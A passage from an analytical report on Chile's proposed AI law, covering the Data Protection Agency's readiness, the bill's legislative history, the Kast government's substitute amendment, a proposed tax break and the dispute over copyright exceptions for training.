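Under the 2024 text, the law takes effect on the first working day of the year after its publication in the official gazette. Publication in either June or late December 2027 would put it into effect on 3 January 2028, but the later publication would leave only days to prepare. The ministry has 12 months from publication to issue its regulation, so the bans could apply for most of a year before the regulation identifies which systems are high-risk. The council's internal rules are due within six months.

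One transitional article also postpones rules that depend on "the regulation of Article 25", but Article 25 sets the fines and doesn't provide for any regulation. The drafters probably meant Article 30, but a company facing an early fine could try to use the error to contest it. The Chamber reduced the transitional articles to one, which may have removed the problem.

### Is the Agency ready?

The Agency was due to be operating by 1 June 2026, six months before the original 1 December start date for Law 21.719. *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reported in August that the Agency was still not operating, and that associations of large companies wanted the law postponed because they lacked legal certainty. Marcelo Drago, a former head of Chile's Transparency Council, accepted that the state was behind but wanted any delay limited to six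 months and used only to get the Agency running, according to Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026).

The government asked for a year. Its bill also enlarged the Agency's governing council from three members to five. The President appoints them with the agreement of two-thirds of sitting senators, or 34 votes in a 50-member Senate. This makes it hard for a government to fill the council with its own supporters, but it also lets the opposition easily keep the council empty. The Senate's constitution committee unanimously approved the bill in general in October, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). At the hearing, former senator Felipe Harboe proposed phasing the law in and keeping its substantive rules in force.

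Senators then shortened the delay to ten and a half months. Rijo (2026), in *Chile's data protection law faces delay to October 15, 2027*, noted on 28 October that all five council seats were still empty. Congress approved the new date in November, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Chamber's vote left the postponement bill ready to become law, and that the bill provides for the early appointment of the council. The government expects the Agency to set its criteria for applying Law 21.719 before October 2027. A column published on 21 November, El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argued that the extra time makes sense only if the state uses it to appoint the council, set up the Agency and publish the guidance on time.

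On this timetable, an AI law published in 2027 would reach the Agency less than three months after the law that founded the Agency took effect. The Agency would be learning how to test AI systems while handling its first data protection cases. The 2024 text covers the AI law's first-year costs from the Ministry of Science's budget, which the Treasury may supplement, and sets aside no money specifically for the Agency.

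The Agency would also have trouble finding the systems it is meant to inspect. Companies classify their own systems, the 2024 text has no public register of high-risk ones, and nobody has to report a serious incident. The Agency would therefore depend heavily on complaints, at least at first. Complaints could work for a banned face-recognition camera that people can see in a shop, but they would work much less well for a hidden ranking like the retailer's.

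## How did the bill pass the Chamber, and what has happened in the Senate?

The Chamber of Deputies took 17 months to pass the Boric government's bill, which has been in the Senate since October 2025. Just after the Senate committee approved the bill in principle, the Kast government filed a different text.

The Supreme Court's opinion, published by the Poder Judicial, cites the Chamber's letter 19.459 of 8 May 2024, and Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2024) records that the Chamber took note of the Court's reply on 1 July. *Sesión Comisión Futuro, Ciencias, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (Acuña, 2023) gives the date of one of the early hearings. CNC, a business federation, tracks the Senate's work week by week in *Movimientos proyectos semanas del 15 al 19 de junio* (2026), and CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) covers the committee's vote.

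| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | The Chamber's science committee hears evidence on the deputies' motion | Acuña |
| 7 May 2024 | The government's bill enters the Chamber | Poder Judicial |
| 1 July 2024 | The Chamber takes note of the Supreme Court's opinion | Facultad de Medicina UC |
| May 2025 | The science committee approves the bill | CCS |
| 13 October 2025 | The Chamber passes the bill | Digital Policy Alert |
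| 15 June 2026 | The Senate's Future Challenges committee continues its study and leaves the rest for a later session | CNC |
| Reported 4 November 2026 | The committee approves the bill in general, unanimously | CNN Chile |
| 4 December 2026 | The government files its substitute amendment | Olmos and Rivera |

### The Chamber's changes

Eleven ministries sponsored the bill. The Ministry of Science defended it on four grounds: AI was spreading in important sectors, it threatened fundamental rights, safe innovation needed rules, and Chile should keep in line with international standards. Many witnesses before the science committee were less convinced. Amunátegui and colleagues collect their objections:

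- Amazon found the definitions of unacceptable and high risk too broad, and saw overlaps with existing laws.
- The Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information, also saw overlaps. It warned against regulating too much or too early, and against restricting systems that people already use.
- ALAI, an association of internet companies, expected a heavy administrative load. It thought the risk categories and the rules on civil liability would create legal uncertainty.
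- A witness named Durán pointed out that a model with many purposes is hard to put in one tier. He or she also criticised the make-up of the Technical Advisory Council, and the new powers for the Data Protection Agency without a clear increase in its budget.

Amunátegui was himself a critic in this debate, and the study cites his 2024 objections to needless definitions and vague principles. Its selection may therefore lean towards the critics, though it does credit the bill with including sandboxes and trying to attract technology investment.

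Boric's government amended its own bill five times during the Chamber stage. After the science committee voted in May 2025, the bill still had to go through the Finance committee, which examines bills that cost public money, and then the floor. On 26 June a ministry adviser briefed companies about it over Zoom. The attendance list in CCS's *Minuta de reunión* (2025) includes the supermarket group Cencosud, the hardware chain Sodimac, the pharmacy chain Farmacias Ahumada, the lithium producer SQM and the state postal company. Few of these companies sell AI. Most would only use it, so the duties on deployers probably worried them more than the rules for building AI systems.

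The deputies must have removed the expert council between June and October. That change and some others, such as the narrower definition of high risk, match what the critics had asked for, though this doesn't prove that the witnesses caused them. The Chamber had already cut the bill back considerably before Kast's government began to describe it as too heavy.

The figure of 128 votes that sometimes appears alongside news of an AI bill in the Chamber belongs to a different bill. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 deputies approved in general a bill against deepfakes, which recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators. That bill is probably Boletín 17.795-19, on realistic AI imitations of a person's image, body or voice.

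### The Senate committee goes first

The bill was already before the Senate's Future Challenges committee when Kast took office in March 2026. In 2023, according to Amunátegui and colleagues, the committee thought Chile was not ready for a framework law on AI and should first work out which existing laws the technology didn't fit. Its working group of experts also discussed regulating the harm AI causes instead of sorting systems by risk, three years before the new government took up the idea of dropping the risk tiers. Chile has held Senate elections since then, so the senators who voted in 2026 did not necessarily share these views.

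The government announced its change of course in the winter. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), published on 30 August, reported that a complete replacement for the bill would arrive within days. It took 96 days, and the committee approved the bill in general while the government was still arguing over its draft.

A unanimous vote to approve the bill in general is weak evidence of support for the risk-based model. According to CNN Chile, the Senate described the aim as a rule proportionate "to the context and actual impact of each technology". Both supporters of risk tiers, which are meant to make rules proportionate to impact, and people who would leave each sector to its own regulator could agree with that aim.

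The full Senate has probably not yet voted on the bill in general, since the last reported vote is the committee's. The filing of an amendment doesn't show whether it has, because the President can amend a bill before or after the general vote.

### What the substitute amendment would change

Olmos and Rivera describe the new text as an "enabling" framework law, meaning that it would allow people to develop, use and adopt AI by default, without prior authorisation. It focuses on the state and leaves penalties to sectoral laws, such as those for banks or hospitals, and to general laws, such as consumer law. Science Minister Ximena Lincolao said the text "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

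| | Chamber text | Substitute amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four | None, according to the government's plan in October |
| Banned uses | A list in Article 7 | Probably no list; whatever other laws forbid stays illegal |
| Permission before launch | Not required | Not required |
| Enforcer | Probably the Data Protection Agency | Whoever enforces the sectoral or general law in question |
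| Fines | Its own; up to 20,000 UTM in the 2024 text | Those in other laws |

The entry on bans is an inference. Lincolao objected that Boric's bill followed a European law designed to prevent risks and prohibit certain uses. A ban without its own penalty would also do little.

The amendment's promise of no prior authorisation changes less than it seems to, because the Chamber text doesn't require any either. The amendment would remove the documentation, logs and other work required for high-risk systems. That would be a real saving for a small firm, and it is a better argument for the amendment than the absence of permits.

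"Focus on the state" could mean that public bodies get duties when they use AI, which would be close to the Universidad Católica study's proposal for audits before the state uses AI to allocate benefits. It could also mean that the state must promote AI and adopt more of it. Duties would protect a person whose benefit application an algorithm rejects, while promotion might only make such algorithms more common.

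### Lincolao's case

Lincolao called the Boric bill "incongruous" in August, and named the United States and Singapore as better examples because they encourage investment. In October she told Cooperativa that the government wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level, and that a country which only watches is "a passenger". In *Ximena Lincolao* (Gómez, 2026), an interview published on her return from a presidential tour of the United States, she said that the choice between innovation and safety is a false dilemma and that fear paralyses. She also accepted that AI would increase unemployment, and put her hopes in training.

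She has a point about experimentation, since the Chamber's broad definition of "use" could impose duties on a research team before it has a product. But senators could fix that by changing the definition, without removing the tiers.

Her foreign examples support her less well. Amunátegui and colleagues report that Singapore has no law directly regulating AI. It relies on rules for financial services and data protection, a testing framework and, since 2024, a framework for generative AI. The United States has relied on self-regulation, but California passed a law for large AI developers in 2025. Neither country has a national framework law. Japan is a closer example. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no risk tiers and mostly prepares for later laws and policies, although companies have some responsibilities under it and are expected to be transparent about how they train and use AI. But Japan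 spent years reviewing its existing laws for gaps before it passed the act, whereas Chile would pass the framework first.

The economic argument is also hard to test. The Universidad Católica study cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which warned that uncertain rules and higher costs could keep European firms out of early AI innovation. That was a prediction, and the EU was still phasing in its AI Act a year later. Chile is also a much smaller market, where most companies will buy AI from abroad. A clear rule on who is responsible for a faulty product may be worth more to these companies than the freedom to build AI themselves.

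### Would other laws do the job?

Critics worry mainly about what will happen to people's rights once the preventive rules are gone. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, Corvalán (2026) reports that experts warn the government must cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Whether the government can do this depends on what the other laws cover.

Some regulators have already started to address AI. The consumer agency, Sernac, has issued guidance on how consumer law applies to AI, the state purchasing body has written model tender terms for AI projects, and the financial regulator has consulted on rules for automated investment advice and algorithmic trading. These bodies know their industries better than the Data Protection Agency would.

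The retailer's hiring software is a harder case. A woman it ranked too low could still use the anti-discrimination law, but the maximum fine in the version Congress passed in 2012 was 50 UTM, or about 3.6 million pesos. The new data protection law, Law 21.719, is stronger. It gives people rights against significant automated decisions based on their data, and its basic maximum fines match those in the 2024 text of the AI bill. So even under the amendment, a company could pay a heavy fine for a hiring system once the postponed data protection law is in force.

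She would lose the evidence that the vendor's documents and logs provide under the risk-based model. Data protection law requires some records, but not a file showing that a ranking is accurate. If no other law required such a file, she would have to prove that the system discriminated even though its maker never had to test for discrimination.

The 2024 text banned live face recognition but made a wide exception for the police. If the amendment has no such ban, the limits on police use would have to come from the constitution, criminal procedure and the data protection law, none of which Congress wrote with a network of cameras in mind. A section on the state's own use of AI would be the obvious place to deal with this.

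### The tax break

Part of the delay came from inside the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that Lincolao's draft had met technical, legal and fiscal objections from the ministry that manages the government's bills, the President's advisers and the Finance Ministry. The fiscal objection concerned a proposal to give technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation.

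A company normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profits over several years. Under 100% accelerated depreciation, it would presumably deduct the full cost in the first year. Suppose a firm pays tax at an illustrative 25% and buys servers for 1,000 million pesos, normally depreciated over five years. Ordinary depreciation would cut its tax bill by 50 million pesos a year for five years, while accelerated depreciation would cut it by the full 250 million in the first year.

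The firm pays the same total tax but gains by paying later. The treasury loses 200 million pesos in the first year and recovers it over the next four. If companies keep buying servers, each year's purchases postpone more tax. Data centres are expensive enough for the early losses to matter to a finance minister, and the benefit would go to firms that might have invested anyway.

The Finance Ministry seems to have prevailed so far. Olmos and Rivera report that tax incentives would be a matter for the debate, which suggests that the filed text doesn't contain the tax break. Senators can discuss it but can't add it, because Chile's constitution reserves tax proposals to the President, so Lincolao would first have to persuade her colleagues in government.

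### Copyright

The dispute over copyright continued after both governments' first drafts. To train a model, a developer copies large numbers of texts, images or recordings, which normally requires the rights holder's permission. Chile's copyright law, Law 17.336, lists the exceptions to this requirement one by one. The 2024 text, by the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, proposed another that would have let developers copy published works for statistical analysis without permission or payment.

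Artists took up the issue early. Christian Torres, executive director of the Unión Nacional de Artistas, discussed the bill in a presentation, *Proyecto de Ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (Torres, 2024). The organisation brings together artists' guilds, unions and collecting societies, and counts defending authors' rights among its main purposes.

The Chamber then changed the bill substantially in the artists' favour. The outline of the Chamber's text in Amunátegui and colleagues includes no changes to copyright law, so the exception that would have made it lawful to train models on unlicensed works had probably gone. *Inteligencia artificial y derecho de autor* (Azuaje Pirela, 2025) describes copyright protection as a fundamental principle of the bill, though it was not among the eight principles of 2024. The Chamber also added copyright infringement to the list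 of incidents, alongside deaths and failures of critical infrastructure. Because "use" includes development, training a model in Chile on unlicensed works might itself count as an incident.

Azuaje Pirela considers this approach incomplete because the bill leaves out criteria needed to settle the main current conflicts. That seems right for AI training, since a principle that copyright deserves protection doesn't establish whether training infringes it or what a licence should cost.

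Kast's government tried again through another bill. A proposed Article 71T of Law 17.336 would have made it lawful to reproduce, adapt or distribute published works "without remuneration or authorisation" if the sole purpose was statistical analysis of language, sound or image data. The Science and Finance ministries defended it as an update for the age of AI. Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, reports that Congress rejected it on 20 May 2026 by 104 votes to 43, with 7 abstentions. The vote must have taken place in the Chamber, since the Senate has only 50 members.

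On 8 July, El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported that Finance Minister Jorge Quiroz had promised a "third version" of the article in the government's wide-ranging economic reform, known as the *megarreforma*. Members of the Senate's Finance committee doubted that it belonged in that reform. The question has now returned to the AI bill, where it started. Olmos and Rivera list the use of protected works among the matters that the substitute amendment leaves for debate.

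Both sides may overestimate what the exception would do. Copyright law is territorial, so a Chilean exception matters mainly for copying done in Chile. The large American and Chinese companies train their models elsewhere, so rejecting the exception would give a Chilean novelist little protection against them. Local developers need the exception, such as those behind the Latin American language model that the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Memoria Institucional* lists among the projects of Boric's term. They are also the least able to pay for licences and the easiest for a Chilean artist to sue.
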